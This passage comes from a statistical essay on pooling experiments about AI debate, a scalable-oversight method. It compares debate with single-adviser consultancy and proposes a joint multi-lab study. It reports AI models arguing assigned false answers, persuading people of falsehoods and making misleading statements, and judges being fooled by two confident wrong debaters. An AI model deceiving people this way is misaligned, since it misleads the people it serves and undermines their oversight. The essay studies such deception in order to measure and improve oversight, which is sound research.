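If the difference is real, it affects Carro and colleagues' result, because their participants could question the consultant but only read a finished debate. Their estimate would then combine the benefit of an opponent with the loss of the chance to ask questions, so it may understate that benefit. Length has had less effect where researchers varied it. Kenton and colleagues cut both debate and consultancy from three rounds to one and found no significant change in model judges' accuracy.

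### Why a regression cannot separate the causes

**Meta-regression** explains differences between studies by their features. With all five causes in the model, the true effect in study *i* is

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × hidden textᵢ + β₂ × debater skillᵢ + β₃ × judge trainingᵢ + β₄ × prior opinionsᵢ + β₅ × interactionᵢ + *u*ᵢ

*u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Each β is the change in debate's log odds ratio when one feature changes and the others stay the same. τ now measures only the variation that the features don't explain.

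The model has six coefficients, plus τ, but there are only five estimates, so infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the estimates perfectly. A sixth comparison could at best determine the six coefficients, leaving nothing from which to estimate τ.

The problem remains even if we drop most of the causes. The three comparisons with a hidden text are also the three in which judges arrived without opinions, so we can add any number to both β₁ and β₄ and subtract it from β₀ without changing the predictions for any of the five studies. We can therefore estimate the difference between β₁ and β₄ from the data, but not their separate values.

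Software will still return an answer if the analyst supplies priors. Suppose the model's only predictors are hidden text and prior opinions, each coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the prior on β₀ is flat, and τ is zero. The five experiments reduce the standard deviation of the hidden-text coefficient from 0.5 to 0.38, so most of the apparent knowledge about hidden text comes from the prior. Infinitely large versions of the same experiments would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.35.

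The three hidden-text comparisons also all used QuALITY's science-fiction stories, with people or models from 2023 as debaters, while the other two used factual claims and later models. Each team chose its own judges, instructions and interface, so a coefficient for hidden text would include the effects of all these differences. A sixth study that broke the pattern, for example by using hidden text with new models, would separate the effects of some of these features, but the regression would attribute anything else unusual about that study to the same features.

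### Partial pooling by task type

A compromise is to let studies of the same type resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The random-effects model then gains a level:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ for the study's task type, τ²)

μ for each task type ~ Normal(μ, ω²)

ω is the standard deviation between task types. Setting it to zero restores the single pool, and a very large ω amounts to analysing hidden-text and other tasks separately. Studies only need to be exchangeable within their type, and the types with each other.

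With τ and ω both 0.2 and the moderate prior on the overall average, the estimated effect is 0.41 for hidden-text tasks and 0.39 for the others. The estimates for the two types were already close, so pooling hardly changes them. The extra level affects predictions more. Debate would have a 93% probability of beating consultancy in a new hidden-text experiment, but an 86% probability in a new type of task, such as reviewing a long computer program. If ω is 0.5, these probabilities are 92% and 67%.

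With only two task types, the data contain almost no information about ω, so the prediction for a new type depends heavily on the analyst's prior. Stating that prior is still better than using the single pool, which sets ω to zero. The statistical model cannot explain why results differ between the types, because the types also differ in prior opinions and in the age of the debating model.

### Language models as judges

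Researchers have few human judgments but can collect model judgments by the thousand. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. If model judges responded to debate as people do, researchers could use their decisions to answer most of the questions above.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study was the first broad test of this kind. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and four judge models of differing ability, all now old. The benefit of debate over judging alone depended on the judge. On tasks without a hidden text, the weakest judge did worse with a debate than alone, and so did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. Of the two in between, one improved significantly and the other did not. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging debates was unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions directly.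 They used no human judges and called for studies that did.

In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. They used coding and visual reasoning problems, let the debaters choose their own answers, and allowed the judge to rule that both were wrong. In the coding experiments with GPT-5-mini debating and the weaker GPT-5-nano judging, when both solutions were wrong, the judge was correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

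The human-judge experiments could not have detected this failure, because one of the two answers was always correct. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that debate raises accuracy from 74% to 81% when one answer is right, and that people react to two wrong answers as GPT-5-nano did. Debate's seven-point gain would disappear if both answers were wrong in about 12% of cases:

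0.88 × 7 points ≈ 0.12 × 51 points

Nobody knows whether people would react that way, but the possibility limits what developers can learn from the pooled estimate if their models sometimes have no right answer to offer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a later paper by the same two researchers and Naman Goyal, is more encouraging. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than after consultancy. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and judges did much less checking after a critic had spoken.

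The paper warns that five pairings cannot separate this condition from general differences in capability, the same problem that arises in meta-regression. It also says that the condition does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, which all five human-judge comparisons used.

In three experiments, human and model judges did the same kind of task under both debate and consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge. The table compares the results of the other two, using log odds ratios calculated here from the published accuracies.

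| Experiment | Judges | Right with debate | Right with consultancy | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 0.73 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 76% | 54% | 0.99 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 57.6% | 48.75% | 0.36 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, told what to believe | 50.75% | 48% | 0.11 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 78.95% | 76.56% | 0.14 |

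Results from model judges overstated debate's benefit to people in Khan and colleagues' experiment and understated it in Carro and colleagues', so no constant correction would fit both. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief was right about 85% of the time before reading anything and became less accurate under both procedures. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% after debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

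Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their model judges probably knew the relevant facts from training, whereas the models in the 2024 experiment had not seen the story containing the answer. They also acknowledge that telling a model to hold a false belief, and then to revise it if the arguments are good enough, gives it conflicting instructions. A person who really holds a false belief, for example about supersonic aircraft, does not face this conflict.

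### Borrowing at a discount

Evidence that is relevant but possibly biased can still count for something. A **power prior** raises its likelihood to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

prior for the human effect ∝ initial prior × (likelihood from model judges)^*a*

With *a* = 0 the analyst ignores the model judges, and with *a* = 1 they count as much as people. Raising a normal likelihood to the power *a* changes its variance from *s*² to *s*² ÷ *a*, as if the experiment had collected only a fraction *a* of its judgments.

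A **bias term** represents the same doubt as a difference δ between the two kinds of judge:

effect for model judges = effect for people + δ, with δ ~ Normal(0, σδ²)

The variance of the borrowed estimate becomes *s*² + σδ².

As an example, take Carro and colleagues' estimate for people, 0.36 with a standard error of 0.31, and their 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. Assume that the second has a standard error of 0.15 and that the initial prior is flat. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3, the borrowed variance is 0.15² + 0.3² = 0.1125, and its precision is 8.9. The precision of the human estimate is 10.4, so the combined estimate is

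(10.4 × 0.36 + 8.9 × 0.11) ÷ (10.4 + 8.9) = 0.24,

with a standard error of 0.23. Without a discount, the estimate would be 0.16 with a standard error of 0.14, and the models would have outvoted the people by four to one. A power prior with *a* = 0.2 gives exactly the same result as the bias term, because 0.15² ÷ 0.2 is also 0.1125.

The two methods diverge as model judgments accumulate. With 100 times as many, the standard error for the model judges would be 0.015. The power prior would still discount them by a factor of five, but a fifth of that many judgments is a very large sample, and the combined estimate would be 0.11. With the bias term it would be 0.23, because model judgments alone cannot show how models differ from people, however many there are. The bias term is therefore the better choice when one kind of evidence is very easy to collect.

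In the two experiments in the table, models differed from people by +0.27 in one and −0.25 in the other (using the judge with assigned beliefs), so 0.3 is a reasonable rough guess for the size of the bias. But the human estimates are imprecise enough to produce gaps of that size by chance, and the bias could be larger for tasks on which nobody has tested people.

Model judges might also help to estimate how much debate's effect varies between tasks, even if they misestimate its average. In *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022) show how to learn a prior for τ from earlier meta-analyses. They fitted one model to 40 medical meta-analyses, with 131 studies in total, and predicted τ for a future one. An analyst could do the same with several multi-task debate experiments that used model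 judges. Röver and colleagues advise erring towards larger values of τ, because underestimating heterogeneity usually does more harm than overestimating it. That advice seems right here too, since people may vary across tasks in ways that models do not.

### Debaters from older models

Four of the five comparisons used language models as debaters, and even the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, was a year old by December 2026. The main worry is that older models were bad at deceiving judges. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 persuaded judges in only 13% of the consultancies in which it defended a wrong answer.

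Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide newer evidence about single advisers. People answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for an assigned answer. In 677 conversations where the person had initially disagreed, the models won people over 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. In terms of consultancy, with truth and falsehood equally common, those listeners would end up right only 55% of the time:

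(0.81 + 1 − 0.71) ÷ 2 = 0.55

The 71% and the 13% come from different tasks, so model progress may not explain the whole gap. The judges in the GPT-4 study read quotations from a story and could catch contradictions. But the newer study also found some differences between models. On the questions in its final experiment, GPT-4.5 abandoned the false answer it was defending in 4.6% of conversations, while GPT-5 never gave up its assigned answer in 702 conversations. GPT-5 also made misleading statements more often when defending a false answer, in 84% of conversations compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

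If consultants have become better liars, consultancy should now be less accurate than it was in 2023. In the human-judge experiments, accuracy in consultancy did fall with successive models, from 80% to 78%, 60% and 49%. But accuracy in debates also dropped, to 70% and 58%, in the last two experiments, which had no hidden text. Either better lying or harder tasks would produce this pattern.

Jones and colleagues also found that the advantage of true arguments over false ones depended on the listener's confidence. They estimated that a true argument was about 17 points more persuasive than a false one for people who had been 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point more persuasive for people who had been 50% confident. A confident person who is right often knows something that contradicts the false argument. Judges in the hidden-text debates started without such knowledge,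 so their high accuracy probably depended on verified quotations.

These conversations are evidence that a lone adviser from a newer model can mislead people, which strengthens the case for testing debate. But none of them had an opponent, so they cannot show that one would undo this, now that the opponent's arguments have improved along with the liar's.

The comparison with human experts may be more relevant today than the one with GPT-4. Human debaters have not changed since 2023, and Michael and colleagues meant them to stand in for capable future systems. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers did so in 65%, although the advisers were ordinary online participants rather than trained debaters.

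A bias term can also discount old evidence. If τ is 0.2 and the GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o comparisons each get an extra bias term with a standard deviation of 0.3, the pooled average falls from 0.40 to 0.38 and its standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 0.18. The average changes little because the three older estimates lie on both sides of it. The calculation assumes that the models' biases are independent of each other. If debate between current models is worse than debate between all earlier ones, perhaps because current models have learned to exploit the same weakness in human judges, every estimate in the pool is too high and reweighting them will not correct the error.

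### Whether to pool at all

One reason to pool is that someone choosing a procedure has to predict its effect in a setting that no experiment has tested. Almost any reader who learned that debate had failed badly in four experiments would expect less of it in a fifth, but refusing to pool assumes that the effect in one experiment is no guide to the effect in another. All five comparisons measure the same contrast, their estimates are compatible, and most are too imprecise to be useful alone. Partial pooling uses each estimate to inform the others while allowing the true effects to differ.

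The case against pooling is that the differences between these experiments are what a developer needs to know about. An average over science-fiction stories and claims about COVID-19 describes neither, and nearly half its weight comes from one experiment if τ is zero. Publishing the average could also discourage people from looking for the conditions under which debate fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a related argument, that the earlier experiments' procedures, tasks and judges differ too much for direct comparison. Instead of reconciling those experiments, it looks for a measurable condition within its own.

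The objection is a strong reason not to use the average as a forecast for every task, but a weaker reason not to pool the studies. An analyst can pool the five human-judge comparisons of debate with consultancy, allow for differences between task types, and use the wide predictive distribution for any new setting. The analyst can add results from model judges only with a bias term. For a task where both debaters may be wrong, even the wide distribution understates our uncertainty, because none of the five experiments included such a case.

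## Whether more studies would settle the question

More experiments would make the estimate of debate's average effect more precise. It now has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.17. They would also show how much the effect varies between settings. But they would not remove that variation, so even a very large pool would leave some doubt about whether debate will help in an untested setting.

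### More judges or more studies

Suppose that *k* studies all have the same standard error *s*. In the random-effects model, each estimate varies around the average effect μ with variance τ² + *s*², and averaging *k* of them gives

variance of the pooled mean ≈ (τ² + *s*²) ÷ *k*.

If τ and *s* are both 0.3, the pooled mean has a standard deviation of √(0.18 ÷ 4) = 0.21 with four studies. Adding six more studies of ordinary size lowers it to √(0.18 ÷ 10) = 0.13. Recruiting more judges for the original four reduces only *s*. Even if unlimited judges brought *s* to zero, the standard deviation would be √(0.09 ÷ 4) = 0.15, which is higher than with ten ordinary studies.

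A standard error of 0.3 takes about 250 judgments. If the total number of judgments *N* is fixed, the variance becomes τ² ÷ *k* + σ₁² ÷ *N*, where σ₁ is the standard error of a single judgment, about 4.7. A thousand judgments then give a standard deviation of 0.21 in four studies, 0.18 in ten and 0.16 in twenty. Of course, every study also needs staff, materials and an interface. If setting one up costs as much as collecting *c* judgments, the cheapest size for each study is

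*n* = (σ₁ ÷ τ) × √*c*,

or about 160 judgments when *c* is 100 and 310 when *c* is 400. The human-expert comparison, with 250 judgments, was a sensible size by this standard.

The formula assumes that each new study is an independent draw from the range of settings. Ten studies that used the same science-fiction stories and language model would share any effects specific to those stories and that model, and averaging would not remove them.

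Measuring τ takes more studies than measuring μ. The estimates have variance τ² + *s*², and the sample variance of *k* estimates has a standard deviation of √(2 ÷ (*k* − 1)) times that sum. When τ² is 0.09 and *s* is 0.3, ten studies estimate τ² with a standard deviation of 0.085, so the estimate could easily be zero even though debate's effect varies. Forty studies, or ten with unlimited judges, would reduce that standard deviation to 0.04. Large experiments are therefore more useful for measuring variation than for measuring the average.

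### A known average and an unknown setting

Even if researchers knew that the average effect was exactly 0.4, debate could still do worse than consultancy in a new setting. The chance of that is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation τ that lies below zero:

τ = 0.3: Φ(−0.4 ÷ 0.3) = 9%

τ = 0.5: Φ(−0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 21%

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. The chance of missing a useful gain is higher. For judges who start at 74% accuracy, a gain of five percentage points requires a log odds ratio of 0.28. Debate would fall short of that in 34% of new settings if τ is 0.3 and in 40% if τ is 0.5.

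Medical trials suggest that these values of τ are realistic. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated a median τ of 0.16 on a standardised scale, with the middle half between 0.09 and 0.30. In log odds, the median is roughly 0.26 and the middle half runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.5. They also simulated what happens when a reader ignores τ and treats one trial's 95% interval as an interval for the average effect across settings. The interval contained that average only 82% of the time, and only 63% when the trial was significant.

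### What selection could do to the pool

The formula also requires the published studies to be a fair sample of all the studies run, and **publication bias** can make them unrepresentative. Suppose that debate's true log odds ratio is 0.2 everywhere and every experiment has a standard error of 0.3. About one experiment in ten would find a significant benefit, and the estimates from those experiments would average 0.73. If researchers published all of them but only a quarter of the rest, the published average would be 0.32. More studies published under the same conditions would reduce the uncertainty around 0.32 without moving the estimate toward 0.2.

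All four papers behind the five comparisons report a result in favour of debate. Both selective publication and a real benefit would produce this pattern. Parrish and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues published null results, which is some evidence against heavy selection in this field, but none of their three papers compared debate with consultancy.

A rough calculation of the effect of unpublished studies holds τ at 0.2 and assumes that each of the five published comparisons has an unpublished counterpart with an estimate of exactly zero and a standard error of 0.35. Including the unpublished comparisons would lower the pooled mean from 0.40 to 0.23. The probability of an average benefit would still be 97%, but the probability that it exceeds five points would fall from 78% to 34%.

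Flexible analysis can have the same effect without anyone hiding a study. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers checked a model's answers to 48 questions by searching online, and half of them also received research guidelines written by the model. Accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without (p = 0.19). But the team had recruited in two waves and changed the instructions and the pay between them. In the first wave, the guidelines significantly reduced accuracy (p = 0.027), and in the second they made no detectable difference. A less careful team could have found a reason to report only the first wave. Recchia and colleagues reported both, labelled the split as exploratory and listed their departures from the registered plan.

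### Correcting for studies that nobody can see

A **selection model** tries to undo publication bias by estimating how much less likely a non-significant study was to appear. Let ω be the probability of publishing such a study relative to a significant one, and let *P* be the probability that a study of this size would be significant. The density of a published estimate *y* is then

(1 if significant, ω if not) × Normal(*y*; μ, *s*² + τ²) ÷ [*P* + ω(1 − *P*)].

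The denominator makes the probabilities of all publishable results sum to one. It is smaller when μ is small, so for a given set of published results, a low ω favours a smaller true effect.

Other corrections use the size of the studies. If small studies are published only when they find large effects, the published effects will grow with their standard errors. PET fits a straight line to that relationship and takes the value at a standard error of zero as the corrected effect. PEESE does the same with the squared standard error.

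Analysts rarely know which correction for publication bias is right, so **robust Bayesian meta-analysis** averages over many. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) extended the method to its present form in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*. It combines each of the four models of ordinary model-averaged meta-analysis with each of nine accounts of publication (no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE), which makes 36 models. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* explains that the models assuming publication bias have a combined prior probability of one half.

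Bartoš and colleagues tried the selection models on nine experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem presented as evidence that people can sense the future. With two selection models that ignored the direction of the effect, the Bayes factor in favour of precognition was 98. Adding four models in which journals prefer significant results in the predicted direction reduced it to 1.9. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) reports that under the full set of 36 models, the Bayes factor stays near or below 1 whatever the width of the prior on the effect. The correction removed an absurd conclusion, but the answer depended heavily on which kinds of bias the analysts included. Even with nine estimates, the publication probabilities remained very uncertain.

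The debate pool has only five studies. Fitting PET to them with the corrected standard errors gives an effect of about 0.56, with a standard error of 0.38 and an interval from about −0.2 to 1.3. The slope is slightly negative, so there is no sign that small studies report larger effects, but the standard error is three times the size of the slope.

A selection model does no better. If ω is one quarter, τ is 0.2, μ has the moderate prior, and the three comparisons with naive p-values below 0.05 count as significant, the pooled mean falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and the probability of an average benefit falls to about 95%. The five estimates fit this assumption about 2.3 times as well as they fit no selection. That is weak evidence, so the choice between 0.40 and 0.25 would depend largely on the prior on ω.

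The model also doesn't fit how these results came to be published. The null result for GPT-4 was published because it was in the same paper as the significant result for human experts. Carro and colleagues' direct comparison was not significant, but their paper's main test, which compared accuracy before and after a debate, was. Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, extended the method to studies that contribute several related estimates. Their version still assumes that selection acts on single estimates rather than on whole studies, and they acknowledge that this is wrong when selection acts on both. For now, these methods are better used to show how far the average would move under stated assumptions. It would be better still to ask the teams working on debate what they have left unpublished.

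### Stopping when the results look good

A team that checks its results as they arrive can stop when they look favourable. If debate makes no difference and the team tests for significance after each of five equal batches, it has a 14% chance of finding p < 0.05, instead of the 5% chance from a single test. With ten batches the chance is 19%. Stopping this way seems to be common. Bartoš and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that around 36% of researchers had stopped collecting data after reaching significance, although critics think the survey overstated the problem.

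Bayesian updating handles this differently. Suppose that the decision to stop depends only on the data collected so far. The probability of getting these data and stopping here is

probability of the data given β × probability of stopping given the data.

The second factor does not depend on the effect β, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled. The posterior is therefore the same whether the team planned 250 judgments or stopped there because it liked the result.

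Bayesian analysis limits false positives in two ways when a team checks its results as data arrive and decides when to stop. If true effects follow the prior, debate helps in at least 95% of the experiments that stop on reaching a 95% probability of a benefit. If debate has no effect, the chance that the Bayes factor in favour of an effect ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however long the team continues.

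Neither guarantee covers a team that uses a bad prior. If a team uses a flat prior and there is no true effect, checking the results ten times gives it about a 10% chance of seeing the probability of a benefit exceed 97.5% at least once. If it keeps collecting data and checking indefinitely, it will eventually see this happen. A prior centred on zero makes early false alarms rarer but does not prevent them all. For any given true effect, an experiment that stopped when its results looked good also tends to overestimate the effect. Experiments that continued after a poor start tend to lower the pooled average, so the errors roughly cancel only if the pool includes those experiments too.

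The argument also does not justify leaving data out. If a team runs three versions of an experiment and reports only the one that reached its threshold, the reported data do not contain everything the decision depended on, and the second factor does not cancel. The same reasoning applies to a whole field, because researchers are more likely to repeat an experiment that looked promising. The number of studies then depends on the early results, which is known as accumulation bias. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) lists the ability to update after each new study as an advantage of robust Bayesian meta-analysis. Updating helps when the early results are in the pool, but not when researchers abandoned a line of work because of results nobody else saw.

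### What 106 experiments settled

Research on people working with AI has a much larger pool of studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured them with Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation between participants.

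People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). As with debate, the result depended heavily on the choice of baseline, which here reversed the sign.

The average loss of 0.23 says little about any single use of AI. The estimated variance of the true effects was 1.19, so τ was about 1.09. If the effects are normally distributed, the chance that a new combination beats the better of its two members is

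Φ(−0.23 ÷ 1.09) = 42%.

This fits the raw results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 effects (44%) were positive. Compared with people working alone, adding AI had a large average benefit, but the same calculation still gives a 16% chance that it makes people perform worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues had enough effects to look for causes of the variation. Human-AI combinations showed a loss when people had to choose between options (−0.27) but not when they had to create something (+0.19). They showed a gain when the human was better alone (+0.46) and a loss when the AI was (−0.54). Whether the AI explained itself or stated its confidence made no significant difference. These findings are useful, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Among the 249 effects where the AI was better alone, the variance was 1.25, no smaller than in the full set. Vaccaro and colleagues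 suspected that causes interact but said they had too few studies to detect this.

The same team has since built a much larger pool. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and read papers, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. Almost none of these were in the earlier set. The averages had the same signs as before (+0.53 and −0.35), and more than 90% of the variation between results was again beyond what chance would produce. AI explanations, which had not mattered in 2024, were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. The team does not claim that the explanations caused the gains, because features of the experiments overlap and it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

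The large pools settled the direction of two averages, and the agreement between two nearly separate sets of studies makes those averages hard to dismiss. But a hospital could not tell from them whether its doctors would do better with a particular AI system. A hundred more debate experiments, each with its own task, judges and rules, would probably also leave little doubt about the average but many possible reasons for the exceptions.

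### Summaries or individual judgments

Pooling published summaries also loses information. Vaccaro and colleagues sometimes had to read numbers off graphs when authors did not answer their emails, and left out experiments whose figures they couldn't recover. In the debate pool, the standard errors depend on guesses about the correlation between a judge's verdicts and about how Khan and colleagues divided their judgments. An analyst could replace both guesses with data if every verdict were available, labelled by judge, question and procedure.

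If the summaries are correct, pooling the individual verdicts would give nearly the same average effect, with nearly the same precision, as pooling the summaries. The individual verdicts are more useful for finding out which judges debate works for. Judges with true and false prior beliefs took part in the same experiments, so comparing them within each experiment removes differences in tasks and debaters that a regression on study averages cannot remove.

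Comparing the effect between groups takes a lot of data. If an experiment with a standard error of 0.3 is split into two equal groups, the effect in each group has a standard error of about 0.42. The difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.6, twice that of the overall effect, so measuring the difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many judgments. Pooling ten such experiments would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.19.

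Released data can also change how researchers interpret a result. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues later analyzed the transcripts. On MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and with 15% lower odds in a second dataset from the same team. They found no such pattern on QuALITY's reading questions.

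Recchia and colleagues suggest that, on the factual questions, people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one learned to catch the model's errors, but it would stop helping once the model knew everything the person knew. The transcripts do not prove this explanation, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reanalysis also treated about 400 conversations as independent. Still, no one could have raised the question from the published accuracies alone. With debate transcripts and their verdicts, researchers could run the same kind of check, for instance on whether judges who ask more questions catch more lies.

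### A shared experiment

An experiment planned jointly by several laboratories could separate causes that the existing studies confound. The design would have to be crossed, with every site using every task with every debater, so that differences between tasks could not come from differences between laboratories or models.

Parts of such a design already exist. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources and collected answers from more than 420 people, alone and with two kinds of AI help. On the questions where the AI was least confident, splitting the problem into parts raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY but did not raise it on three tests of spotting deception. Averaging over tasks would have hidden this difference. They used only one AI model, so their experiment cannot show whether the pattern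 depends on the model.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of AI help for people checking facts. The researchers recruited from one pool and launched the studies in each round at the same time, which avoids confusing the effects of practice with those of procedure, a problem in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Practice matters because Jain and colleagues found that even the best form of help stopped working as people gained experience, and that more leading forms became harmful.

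In one possible design, six sites each recruit 96 judges. There are eight tasks, four with a hidden text and four without. The four sets of debaters are three language models of different ability and a group of trained people. Each judge completes one session per task, with four debates and four consultancies in random order. That makes 4,608 judgments across all sites. All sites use the same instructions, turn limits, payments and software, and judges do not learn the right answers until they have finished.

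The design should account for variation between questions as carefully as variation between judges. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the standard deviation between questions was 0.85 on the log odds scale, compared with only 0.29 between participants. A new study should therefore use many questions, perhaps 72 per task, and use each one in both a debate and a consultancy with every set of debaters, so that the question's difficulty cancels out when the two are compared.

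The next table shows how precisely this design would measure the average effect across similar tasks, debaters and sites. It assumes a total τ of 0.3, from variation between tasks (0.2), debaters (0.2) and sites (0.1), and ignores smaller differences in how much debate helps from one judge or question to another.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Number in the design | Contribution to the variance |
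|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0050 |
| Debaters | 0.2 | 4 | 0.0100 |
| Sites | 0.1 | 6 | 0.0017 |
| Judgments | 4.7 | 4,608 | 0.0048 |
| Total | | | 0.0215 |

The standard deviation of the average is √0.0215 = 0.15. Ten separate studies of 250 judgments would do slightly better with about half as many judgments. Adding two more sets of debaters would reduce the standard deviation slightly more than doubling the number of judgments would.

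Crossing the tasks and debaters would allow comparisons between sets of debaters and between types of task. The difference in debate's benefit between two sets of debaters would have a standard error of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The difference between tasks with and without a hidden text would also have a standard error of about 0.2, compared with almost 0.3 from the five published comparisons, and would no longer be confounded with the age of the model.

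If money allowed, two additions would be worth their cost. Double consultancy, which removes the experts' replies to each other, would show whether judges need those replies or only the second expert. A separate set of questions on which both answers are wrong would test whether people share the weakness that Elasky and Nakasako found in model judges.

### A stopping rule

The sites could save effort by agreeing in advance to stop once the answer is clear enough. For example, they might stop when the posterior probability that debate raises accuracy by more than five points is above 95% or below 5%, or after 4,608 judgments at the latest. They would check this probability only when every site had completed a balanced block of sessions, so that every task and debater had equal weight.

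The sites must specify which average the rule uses. Suppose the true average is 0.4, judges start at 74%, and the prior is flat. For the average over the tasks, debaters and sites in the experiment, only the judgments add uncertainty. The standard error after the last session would be 4.7 ÷ √4,608 = 0.07, and the probability of a useful gain would typically reach 96%. For the average over all similar settings, uncertainty about tasks, debaters and sites remains, and the probability would typically level off at about 83% even with unlimited judgments. A rule based on this wider average might never take effect, and the sites would pay for thousands of sessions that could not change the answer. They should apply the rule to the average over the settings they test, and also report the wider average and the predictive distribution for a new setting.

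If the stopping rule is met early, the remaining sessions can go to tasks where it is still unclear whether debate helps. A Bayesian analysis permits this because the choice depends only on data included in the analysis. Before starting, the sites should simulate the whole procedure with true effects of 0, 0.28 and 0.4, and publish how often it would stop with the wrong conclusion. They should also commit to releasing every transcript and verdict, whatever the result.
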